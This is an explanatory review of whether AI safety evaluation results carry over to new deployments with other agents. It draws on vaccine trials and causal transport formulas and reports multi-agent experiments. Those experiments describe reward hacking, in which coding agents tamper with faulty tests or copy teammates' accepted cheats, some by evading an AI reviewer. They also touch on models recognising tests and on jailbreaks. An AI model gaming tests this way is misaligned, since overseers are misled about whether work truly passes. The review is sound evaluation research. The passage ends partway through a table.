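# Carrying AI safety evaluation results over to new deployments when effects depend on other agents and systems

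## What a safety evaluation result claims about other settings

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves in situations where it could do harm. Usually a developer or an outside tester assembles a set of requests or tasks, runs the system on them, scores each response and reports a rate. AI companies publish such results before they release a model, and regulators have begun to base oversight decisions on them. People use the rate mainly to predict how the system will behave with customers, tasks and surrounding software that the testers never saw.

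That reading is an inference and can fail. Kaur (2026) sets out three requirements for this inference in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (red-teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker).

A claim about other settings needs enough test data. If a model responds harmfully to a share p of requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used public test set, has 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on one request in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 requests. Passing all 520 does show that the failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.57%, or one in 174.

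The test inputs must also represent the inputs in deployment. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark requests scored 0.19 against each other and 0.055 against the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, and attackers' requests may look much more like the benchmarks. Whatever the size of this gap, finding no failures on one distribution of requests puts no upper limit on harm under another without an assumption that links the two.

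Last, the model's safe behavior has to extend beyond the test items. A model may refuse a request in one wording but comply when an attacker puts it in the past tense, another language, code or a role-play.

All of this assumes that the inputs form a population a tester could in principle sample. That is already a strong assumption for open-ended use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a user's next message may depend on the model's last response, the interface and the workflow around it. An evaluator then has to say which process of interaction the test represents and why that process suits the intended use.

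### Factors, effects and settings

A *safety-relevant factor* is something a developer or deployer can vary that may change how often harm occurs, such as a safeguard, an instruction, a permission or the choice of model. The *outcome* is the event someone counts, such as a fraudulent payment or a leaked file. The *setting* is the set of conditions under which the system runs, in a test or in use. It includes tasks, users, tools, rules and other AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools. The *ecosystem* is made up of the parts of the setting that can act and change on their own, such as other agents, people, institutions and rival products.

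An *effect* is the difference a factor makes to the outcome, compared with a stated alternative. With e for the ecosystem and c for the rest of the setting, it is

Δ(c, e) = P(harm | factor present, c, e) − P(harm | factor absent, c, e).

The effect is *fixed* if Δ is the same for every e, and *ecosystem-dependent* if the size or sign of Δ changes with e.

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent must ask a member of staff before it pays an unfamiliar supplier. In testing, this rule cuts fraudulent payments from 4 in 100 orders to 1 in 100, an effect of three percentage points. That figure holds for the suppliers and staff in the test. After deployment, dishonest suppliers may learn to pass as familiar ones, and staff who get approval requests from twenty agents instead of one may stop reading them. In either case, the rule would prevent less fraud even though the company had changed neither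 the agent nor the rule.

Anyone who calls an effect fixed also has to say on which scale. Suppose attempts at fraud rise from 4 in 100 payments to 20 in 100, and the rule still stops three quarters of them. Fraudulent payments now fall from 20 in 100 to 5 in 100, so the proportional effect is unchanged, but the difference has grown from 3 percentage points to 15.

An evaluation result describes an effect only if it states what is being compared and over which population. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a team that tries two jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to drop its refusals) on one system and finds success rates of 65% and 40%. The claim that the first method is better in general is about the rates the two methods would have over a whole population of attacks under given conditions. Statisticians call the observed figure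 an estimate and the target quantity an estimand. If a drug trial compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, adding patients would not make the comparison valid, because the estimands differ. Chouldechova and her co-authors find that the same mistake is common in published jailbreak studies.

Even a single score describes a model in a particular setting rather than the model itself. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a crossed evaluation of five safety benchmarks, concludes that the scores depend on the test protocol. Kaur lists four things besides the model that affect a harm rate: how testers elicit the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling. For this reason, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, want evaluation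 reports to document the system version, the environment, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly says that each experiment with human participants should state the population, task, organisation and AI implementation for which its findings are meant to hold.

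### Why an accurate result may not carry over

Sometimes a score doesn't measure what the test was meant to measure, for instance because an agent looked up the answers online. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) class this as a failure of internal validity. They distinguish it from external validity, which is whether an accurately measured capability carries over to deployment. The discussion below assumes that the score is accurate, but even an accurate score can mislead readers about a new setting.

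The inputs in a safety test may differ from those in deployment. Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model in a few lines and ask what it would do. An agent built on the same model receives a stream of emails, files and chat messages and has to find the relevant facts itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to the short descriptions are unlikely to represent the agent's behavior, though they concede that the question is empirical and still open.

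The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that some frontier systems now do this, and that it has already undermined the validity of some evaluations.

A safety evaluation result may also fail to carry over because a system's effects depend on other actors, who may differ in the new setting. This problem remains even if an evaluator draws test inputs from real traffic and removes the signs that give a test away, because people and agents made the recorded requests in response to an earlier system, under earlier conditions. Harm also depends on what others do after the output. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that harm usually comes from how the environment responds to an output, so two identical outputs can have different consequences.

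How much this matters today varies widely between deployments. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) asked a selection of companies how they were using agents in mid-2026. None of the companies had deliberately connected different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, and many customer-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict guardrails. Yet agents working for different employees were already interacting through shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' own agents had begun to use company services. For many deployments, then, the ecosystem still consists mostly of people and institutions, but that could change.

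### Vaccination as an example of dependence

Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for much longer. They call it *dependent happenings*. How often an infection occurs depends on how many people already have it, and a vaccine changes that number. Causal inference generally assumes no interference, meaning that one person's outcome does not depend on the treatment other people get. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* notes that this assumption usually fails for infectious diseases.

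When one person's vaccination can affect another person's outcome, "the effect of the vaccine" can refer to more than one quantity. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* defines these effects by the groups they compare. The direct effect compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people in the same population. The indirect effect compares unvaccinated people in a population with some vaccination with unvaccinated people in a population with none.

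*Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection* (Deen and Clemens, 2021) describes a cholera vaccine trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, where chance and uneven participation left some neighbourhoods with far more vaccinated people than others. Among people who had received a placebo, there were 7 cholera cases per 1,000 in the areas with the lowest coverage and 1.5 per 1,000 in the areas with the highest. Since these people were unvaccinated, the difference came from vaccination among their neighbours, or possibly in part from whatever made participation uneven.

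The direct effect also changes with coverage. A vaccine cannot reduce a recipient's risk by more than the risk an unvaccinated neighbour faces. It could therefore prevent at most 7 cases per 1,000 recipients in the low-coverage areas and at most 1.5 in the high-coverage areas. A trial run only in the high-coverage areas would have made the same vaccine look much less useful.

So a trial at one level of coverage does not give the effect at another. Results for a pneumococcal vaccine in Finland show this. According to *Evaluation of the indirect impact of the 10-valent pneumococcal Haemophilus influenzae protein*, the Finnish trial never reached high coverage and found no consistent protection of the unvaccinated. Three years after the vaccine entered the national programme, researchers saw a marked fall in one of the same outcomes among young unvaccinated children. The later evidence is observational,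 and the Finnish researchers acknowledge its many possible biases, but they still think it describes the indirect effect better than their trial did.

Typhoid vaccine trials show that we can know an effect depends on other people without knowing the form of that dependence. A trial in Kolkata found that vaccinating a neighbourhood gave its unvaccinated residents 44% protection. A trial of similar design in Karachi detected no such protection, and Deen and Clemens suspect the reason was that it vaccinated only children, which left adults free to pass the infection on. A trial in Dhaka also found little indirect protection. Low coverage was a plausible explanation there, since about 20% of residents were vaccinated, compared with 57% in Kolkata. In *The association between vaccine coverage and herd protection*, Zhang, Ahmmed and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Dhaka data by coverage in households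 and schools and found no significant protection at any level. However, their intervals were very wide, with the typhoid rate among unvaccinated residents of the vaccinated areas between 0.43 and 1.91 times the rate in the control areas. The cities also differed in vaccine type and local transmission.

The same question arises when some agents in a market carry an AI safeguard and others lack it, but it is harder to answer. A health authority can measure coverage as a single number, whereas the ecosystem around an AI system has many dimensions, and some of its members may change their behaviour because of the safeguard.

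### What to evaluate: model, system, supply chain or ecosystem

Evaluators can draw the boundary of what they test in several places. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This distinction can matter legally. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material, it faulted them rather than the underlying model because components they had added had drawn out the behaviour.

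The supply chain beyond the system includes the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who adds instructions and filters, and the user who sets preferences. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use *cascade* for the way effects build up as these components feed into one another. Their example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside classification service classifies the combination as a crisis. A language model then receives a crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply to match. The episode ends with a formal report on the employee, which can happen without any component malfunctioning.

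An audit of the language model alone would miss this, because the model's output was reasonable given its input. An audit of the finished application might catch the unwanted report, but auditors would struggle to trace it to the combination that caused it. Each company typically sees only the parts it manages, so no one is well placed to investigate. Neumann and Singh's case is conceptual, and they do not measure how often cascades cause harm.

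*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) shows how add-ons that give an agent new abilities can pass a safety check separately but fail it together. For example, one add-on can read files and another can send data over the network. Each passes a policy that forbids combining these abilities, but the pair fails because it allows data theft. The combination only creates the opportunity, however. In a control experiment, the model complied most often, in 17 of 18 cases, with no add-ons installed, so its own disposition seems to determine whether it acts on such an opportunity.

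That last result is one of several good arguments for testing models by themselves. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) credit benchmarks with running at scale and giving every model the same tasks, though they argue that benchmarks reveal little about the longer-term consequences of use. Other laboratories can repeat a model-level test, and the test can be small. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails once in a hundred times has at most a 5% chance of getting through 299 requests without a failure. Testing a model by itself also holds everything else constant, which is how one isolates the effect of a single factor. Neumann and Singh want cascade audits to complement model evaluations rather than replace them.

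Some failures depend little on the other agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, calls an effect *inherited* if it stays largely the same after researchers remove the relation between the agents. For an inherited effect, a change in the other agents is no reason to distrust a test of one agent alone. Other failures grow through interaction or appear only in combination. Researchers can find out which kind a deployment faces by testing it with and without the other agents.

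## Testing whether other agents change the measured effect

Before relying on an evaluation result in a new deployment, a tester can change the ecosystem on purpose and see whether the number moves. Two different numbers may move. The harm rate may be higher among other agents than for one agent alone, and a safeguard may also prevent more or less harm there. Someone who wants to know whether a safeguard will work elsewhere needs to test the safeguard's effect. That takes four conditions: the system with and without the safeguard, in one ecosystem (e₀) and in another (e₁). The quantity of interest is

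D = Δ(c, e₁) − Δ(c, e₀),

which is zero if the effect is fixed. An experiment that varies only the ecosystem can show that the harm rate depends on other agents, but it leaves D unknown.

Estimating D precisely takes many runs. When harm rates are near 50% and the runs are independent, n runs in each of the four conditions give a 95% interval of about ±1.96/√n around D. With 84 runs per condition, the interval is about ±21 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 9,600 runs per condition. A small test can detect strong dependence but can't rule out moderate dependence.

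### Choosing the comparison

The right comparison depends on what the other agents might contribute to the failure. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026), the *SoK* survey of multi-agent security, distinguishes four roles that interaction can play.

| Role of interaction | What happens without it | Comparison to run |
|---|---|---|
| The failure is inherited | It stays about the same | One agent alone and the same agent among others |
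| Interaction makes the failure worse | It still occurs, but less often or with less impact | One agent alone and the same agent among others |
| Interaction creates the failure | It disappears | Each part separately and all parts together |
| The failure exists only between several parties | The question has no meaning | The same group with one relation changed |

Collusion requires at least two agents, so a single-agent baseline is useless for testing it. The tester has to keep the group and change how its members interact, for example by blocking messages between two of them.

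Few published evaluations include the comparison needed to test whether other agents change the measured effect. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations. In 21, a single agent could also have produced a failure that was studied, but only six of those ran a single agent for comparison. In 36, at least one failure had no single-agent counterpart, and 12 of those varied the relevant relation between agents. Many of the others showed that an attack worked in a multi-agent system without showing that the interaction mattered.

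Even comparing a team of agents with a single agent can mislead, because the two setups usually differ in several ways. Besides having more members, the team may have longer instructions, a shared file and a different rule for what counts as finished. Yang and colleagues advise changing one such feature at a time where possible, and otherwise reporting which features changed together.

The tester should also control each agent's *exposure*, which is what it sees or receives from the agents around it, such as the number of teammates' cheats it can see. In a running team, exposure and behaviour can have a common cause. If a task encourages cheating, an agent and its teammates will all cheat, even if the agent never looks at their work. Assigning exposure at random removes this problem. This is much easier with software than in a vaccine trial, because a tester can run the same model on the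 same task under every level of exposure.

### Cheating among coding agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used these designs in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. An agent here is one model session, counted again in each round. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in automated grading. Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish. Honest agents reported the faulty test or submitted code that failed, while cheating agents made the faulty test pass.

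When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds, with a shared record of what each teammate had last submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round 33% cheated, although the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase not to teamwork but to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among single agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence. In a later experiment with teams of 7 or 256 and an empty record, only 2 of 314 agents cheated.

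Teammates' behavior, on the other hand, mattered a great deal. In the live teams, 94% of agents that could see an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This difference probably overstates the effect of exposure, because exposure wasn't assigned and cheats would have appeared mostly in teams whose problem encouraged cheating. Vaid therefore also planted records containing zero to three accepted cheats, with 78 agents in each condition.

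| Model | No cheat in view | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, the model in the live teams, one planted cheat raised the rate by 52 points. This is a large effect, but well short of the 90-point gap between the live groups. In all three models, most of the effect of planted cheats came from the first one.

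All five OpenAI models in the study and two small open models copied, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which puts its cheating rate under these conditions below about 3.5%. For this model and this exposure, the result of testing one agent alone would have carried over.

Not all Claude models show this resistance. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained open models until they cheated on coding tasks, then showed their passing code to other models as reference material. Given ten examples of a cheat that changed how the test software reports failures, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When the cheat instead ended the test run early, the rate for Opus 4.7 was 19%. Hu and colleagues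 suggest that the first cheat looks more like ordinary test infrastructure. They also note that a low rate can mean a model failed to recognise or carry out the cheat. Vaid thinks this unlikely for Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every time. A finding that other agents do or do not change a model's behaviour therefore applies to the model and kind of exposure tested.

#### Labels, reviewers and warnings

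Vaid also varied how the record described the cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record ended with a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves, plausibly because even a rejected cheat shows a method that gets past the test when every honest solution in view has failed. The reviewer would have scored almost perfectly on an evaluation that counted only the cheats it caught, and the later cheating would not have been measured.

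The experiments on warnings from honest teammates come closest to the four-condition test of a safeguard. When the record had no labels, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents, a fall of 43 points. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. In Vaid's other experiments, about 96% copied an accepted cheat without a warning, which puts the warning's effect here at roughly 14 points. A developer who had tested warnings only on unlabelled records would have expected three times that reduction. The channel also mattered. An honest agent's note explaining why it had stopped, placed in the record above its code, made almost no difference, with 78 of 84 agents copying the cheat compared with 81 without the note.

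#### Networks of 256 agents

To see whether a single cheat could spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%.

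Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison groups agents by what their neighbours did, so it has the same weakness as the comparison between live teams. Agents in a network also influence each other, so for some questions the effective sample size is closer to 12 than to several thousand. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where linked agents had neighbours in common, but Vaid says the design had little power to detect such a difference.

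When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, but cheating did persist under other conditions. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

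Every task was a programming problem that agents could not pass honestly, which gave them an unusually strong temptation to cheat. Seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to raise cheating from 0% to 14%. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results show how cheating spreads, not how often it starts in real use. The first 14 experiments all used gpt-5.6-luna. When an agent had written the cheat, 48 of 84 agents copied it, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written. Testers who write their own bad examples may therefore underestimate how much a system depends on its ecosystem.

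### The order and number of agents

Exposure also depends on the order in which agents act. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) changed only the order in which four agents spoke. The agents, in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, assessed 5,760 invented credit applications. Each agent read the application and everything earlier agents had written about it, and the last agent made the decision. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% across the 24 possible orders.

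It is uncertain how far this extends to stronger models. The range was 21.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 21.2 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, though the Qwen figure covers only eight orders and would probably widen with more. Bajaj and colleagues argue that sensitivity to order grows with scale, but their full results show it shrinking by more than half between the small model and the large ones. Their main text also gives the 70-billion-parameter models a range of 14 points, which does not match those results. Agreement among agents did increase with scale, from about 90% of cases with the small model to over 99.9% with the large ones. The small model's agents corrected about 20% of earlier errors, while the large models' agents almost never corrected any.

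None of these models is close to the frontier in late 2026. Order effects are probably smaller in current models, but 21 points is far from zero, and near-total deference to earlier agents would be concerning at any scale. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of speaking first, because reordering the agents changes who makes the final decision, and the four roles had different priorities. Approval rates don't measure harm, so the range shows instability but not which order is safer.

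The order of agents may matter less when they share a goal and the question has a correct answer. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), accuracy was 87.2% with a fixed order and 86.9% with a random order for each question. To test order in a debate, a tester can copy the design of *When Order Matters* (2026), which mirrors the speaking order while keeping the models, questions and protocol the same.

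Testers with a limited budget might start with borderline cases. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) compares the judgments of isolated agents with those of interacting populations, in scenarios where an agent can dismiss an event or escalate it. Interaction changed little in clear cases. But for two borderline scenarios that differed only in one minor record, it made the gap between the judgments several times larger. Isolated agents' answers in this borderline range already depended on which option came first. Shuffling the options for a single agent takes little compute and may show where interaction will matter.

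Testing one team size is not enough either. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow a majority in groups of 20 to 500, and found the tendency about as strong or slightly stronger in larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the effect of size was non-linear and differed between models, so a tester cannot safely extrapolate linearly from a team of four to a population of four hundred.

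### A large study that found small effects

Running a model inside a scaffold (software that organises its work into several steps or calls) does not always change its safety scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same benchmark questions directly and through three scaffolds. The questions covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated views). Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

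One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer, which the first could then revise. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Gringras had set a margin of ±2 points in advance and used an equivalence test, which requires the whole 90% interval for the change to lie inside the margin. Both scaffolds met this requirement. This is stronger evidence that the scaffolds have little effect than finding no significant difference, which can happen simply because a study is too small.

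The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave the parts to separate calls of the model and combined the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, but much of that loss was a measurement artefact, because most questions were multiple-choice and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. Gringras logged the inputs to the separate calls and found signs of the options in only 8 of 423. On a subset of 200 questions, putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four models and none of it in a fifth, Llama 4.

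These results are compatible with Vaid's, because the critic was a copy of the same model, told to look for unsafe or false answers, and there was no teammate's misconduct to copy. Yang and colleagues would not count such a pipeline as a multi-agent system if all its steps stay within one participant. The study is good evidence against assuming that extra steps or a critic make a model less safe, but much weaker evidence about agents that have their own tasks, owners or records of past behaviour.

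The small averages also hide large changes for particular models and kinds of question. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average over five models changed by 0.4. The critic raised accuracy on bias questions from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage didn't contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage did. Someone deploying one model for one kind of task should therefore run the equivalence test on that combination rather than rely on the average.

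### Telling dependence from an artefact

A change in the score after adding other agents is evidence that the score depends on them only if nothing else changed. The first check is to log exactly what each agent received, as Gringras did. If the logs had covered only final answers, the options missing from the agents' inputs would have looked like a loss of safety.

If the logs reveal another difference, the tester can test its effect separately from that of the presence of other agents. Vaid did this by giving the acceptance sentence to agents working alone and removing it from agents in teams. Restoring whatever went missing is a similar test, but it can introduce other changes. When Gringras restored the answer options, the prompts also gained an instruction to consider them, so the recovery may have more than one cause.

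Showing the tested agent harmless work from other agents serves as a placebo control. If teammates' honest work shifts the score as much as cheating work does, the likely cause is the extra text or the change of format. Hu and colleagues ran this kind of control by repeating their experiment with code from source models that had gone through only one of the two training stages that together produced cheating. Copying was close to zero, so receiving another agent's code was not enough to cause it.

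Scoring can also create a false difference between conditions. An error in the code Gringras used to read answers once produced a false gap of 48 points. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an account of an earlier version of the study, Gringras says the scores looked normal until someone compared them with the raw responses. Judging refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings, partly because the longer answers that scaffolds produce looked like partial compliance. A tester should score both conditions with the same method, then rescore a sample with a different method and read some of the responses.

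Evidence for a mechanism makes it more credible that a measured effect really depends on other agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than a team. After adjustment for whether the agents tested for problems, discovered them and fixed them, the gap shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. That alone is weak evidence that these behaviours caused the gap, since they were not assigned at random. But naming one agent as safety lead raised the team's score by 26 points, and the same behaviours accounted for most of that gain. This fits the idea that each team member leaves safety to the others.

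An artefact found in the test may also be present in the deployed product. If the deployed pipeline also drops the answer options, or the deployed instructions contain the acceptance sentence, users will get the worse behaviour. A developer can fix the instructions by removing the sentence, but if the score depends on what other agents do, the developer has to find out what those agents will be doing in the new setting.

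## Adjusting a result for a new setting

A developer can sometimes reuse an old test result in a new setting if they know what the other agents there do. If the test measured how often an agent misbehaves at each level of exposure, and the new setting differs only in how common each level is, the developer can average the same rates, weighting each by how common its level is in the new setting. Demographers have long used this method to compare death rates between populations with different age distributions.

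*Transport* means inferring an effect in a *target* setting from results in a *source* setting, under stated assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out which assumptions justify this inference. They complain that earlier writers mostly listed threats to generalisation and rarely said when a result does carry over. Their explanation is that citing threats makes researchers look prudent, while stating assumptions invites attack.

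### Marking what differs between settings

A *causal diagram* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Each variable has a *mechanism*, a function that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from unobserved noise. A missing arrow represents an assumption that there is no direct effect.

The notation P(y | do(x)) stands for the probability of outcome y when someone sets the variable X to the value x, as in a randomised experiment. It can differ from P(y | x), the probability of y in cases where X happened to equal x. Setting X removes the arrows into it in the causal diagram, because its usual causes no longer determine its value.

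A *selection diagram* is the causal diagram that two settings share, plus a mark S with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that its mechanism is the same in both settings. If every variable needed a mark, we couldn't use an experiment in the source setting to predict results in the target setting.

For coding agents like those in Vaid's experiments, let X be something the developer controls, such as an instruction, Z the number of accepted cheats an agent can see, and Y whether it cheats. Teammates behave differently in the test and in deployment, so Z gets a mark:

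S → Z → Y ← X

Transport is possible if Z separates Y from S. In words, once we know x and z, learning which setting the agent is in gives no further information about y. In symbols, the condition is

(Y ⊥ S | Z, X) in the diagram without the arrows into X.

Checking the condition means looking at every path between S and Y. Holding a variable fixed normally blocks any path that runs through it. The only path here runs through Z, so holding Z fixed blocks it and the condition holds.

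The adjustment would fail if the deployment used a different model, because the mechanism for Y would differ too. S would then have an arrow directly into Y, and adjusting for other variables could not block it.

The other problem is a hidden common cause. Suppose some tasks make cheating more tempting, which affects both how many cheats an agent sees and whether it cheats. Arrows from S and from temptation then both point to Z. Holding Z fixed opens the path between them instead of blocking it, because among agents with the same exposure, the setting is correlated with the kind of task. The developer would have to measure the kind of task and include it in z.

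### The transport formula

The formula follows in three steps. P is a probability in the source and P* a probability in the target.

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)), by the rules of probability

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)), because z separates y from the differences between settings

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), if the factor does not affect z.

The adjustment takes the response at each level of z from the source experiment and weights it by how common that level is in the target. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. They take the effect at each age from Los Angeles and weight it by New York's age distribution.

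To transport an effect, one applies the formula with the factor and again without it, then subtracts the second result from the first. The overall effect can therefore differ between ecosystems even though the effect at each level of z is the same in all of them.

The last step fails if the factor changes z. The weights must then be P*(z | do(x)), the distribution of z in the target once the factor is in place. Pearl and Bareinboim show that these weights can sometimes be estimated from observational data in the target, provided nothing unmeasured affects both the factor and z.

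More complicated diagrams may need longer formulas, and the simple graphical tests in *External Validity* miss some of them. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a method that derives a formula whenever the diagram allows one.

### Reweighting a cheating rate

Vaid's cheating rates for gpt-4.1, 9% with no accepted cheat in view and 86% with one, are enough for a worked example. If 5% of agents in a deployment see one accepted cheat and the rest see none, the predicted cheating rate is

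0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × 86% = 12.9%.

If 40% see one, it is

0.60 × 9% + 0.40 × 86% = 39.8%.

Pooling Vaid's conditions with zero, one and three cheats would give 63%, an average weighted only by how many agents Vaid assigned to each condition. With 78 agents per condition, the 95% intervals from sampling error alone are about ±6 points for the 12.9% and ±5 points for the 39.8%. The total uncertainty is larger because the agents worked on at most 17 different problems.

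The same calculation works for a safeguard. In another experiment, Vaid placed a note about the test's known fault above the accepted cheat, and gpt-4.1's cheating fell from 86% to 44%. Here the calculation assumes that the note appears only next to a cheat, and so doesn't affect agents who see none.

| Agents who see one accepted cheat | Cheating without the note | Cheating with the note | Effect of the note |
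|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 2.1 points |
| 40% | 39.8% | 23.0% | 16.8 points |
| 100% | 86% | 44% | 42 points |

A developer who tested the note only on agents that could see a cheat would report an effect of 42 points. In the deployment with 5% exposure, the effect would be a twentieth of that, or 2.1 points.

### What the calculation assumes

The developer has to measure exposure (z) in the target setting. For gpt-4.1, each percentage point of exposure adds 0.77 points to the predicted rate, so misjudging exposure by 10 points shifts the prediction by 7.7 points.

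The evaluation must also have covered every level of z that occurs in the target. Vaid's records contained at most three accepted cheats, so there is no value to put in the formula for an agent that sees ten. These tasks also all had a faulty test, so in a deployment where most tests are sound, the 12.9% and 39.8% apply only to the tasks with faulty ones.

Agents must respond to z in the same way in both settings, and this condition can easily fail, as the note shows. If the deployed system's records already carried such notes and the test's records did not, the predicted rate at 40% exposure would be 39.8%, while the true rate would be 23.0%. The developer could fix this by including the note in z, but only after noticing that it mattered. Some differences in wording have smaller effects. The rate fell only from 86% to 80% when a header said the record was for information only.

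Finally, the deployment must not change z. This condition is doubtful for cheating, because once one agent's cheat is accepted, it becomes part of what the next agent sees.

### Choosing what to adjust for

A variable can predict the outcome well and still be the wrong one to reweight by. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the trial in Los Angeles recorded language skill instead of age. Skill has no effect on the outcome but is a proxy for age. If New Yorkers differ in skill only because they learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result carries over unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If they differ because they are older, the unadjusted result is wrong. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using data on skill, treatment and outcome, so they need to know the mechanisms to decide whether to reweight.

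Team size could be similarly misleading for AI agents. Larger teams may expose their members to more cheats, but the relationship between size and exposure can differ from one company to the next. A developer who wants to adjust for exposure should therefore count the cheats each agent can see.

*Transportability without Graphs* (Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou, 2026) presents a method that can help when nobody knows the causal diagram. The method searches for a set of variables that, once conditioned on, make the response in the source experiment match the association in the target's own records. If it finds no such set, it returns no estimate. In one of the paper's examples, adjusting for one variable works but adding a second creates bias, so adjusting for every available variable is not a safe default. The method needs outcome data from the target, which a developer will have only after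 a pilot.

The state of the task can matter as much as the other agents. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomised whether to intervene at each eligible decision within a run, and the agent then carried on. In one experiment, a Qwen3.5 Flash agent had up to six attempts at a coding problem. After each of the first five failures, it received either a neutral note or adversarial feedback encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules forbade.

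| State when the feedback arrived | Increase in rule violations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 points | 0.6 to 6.1 |
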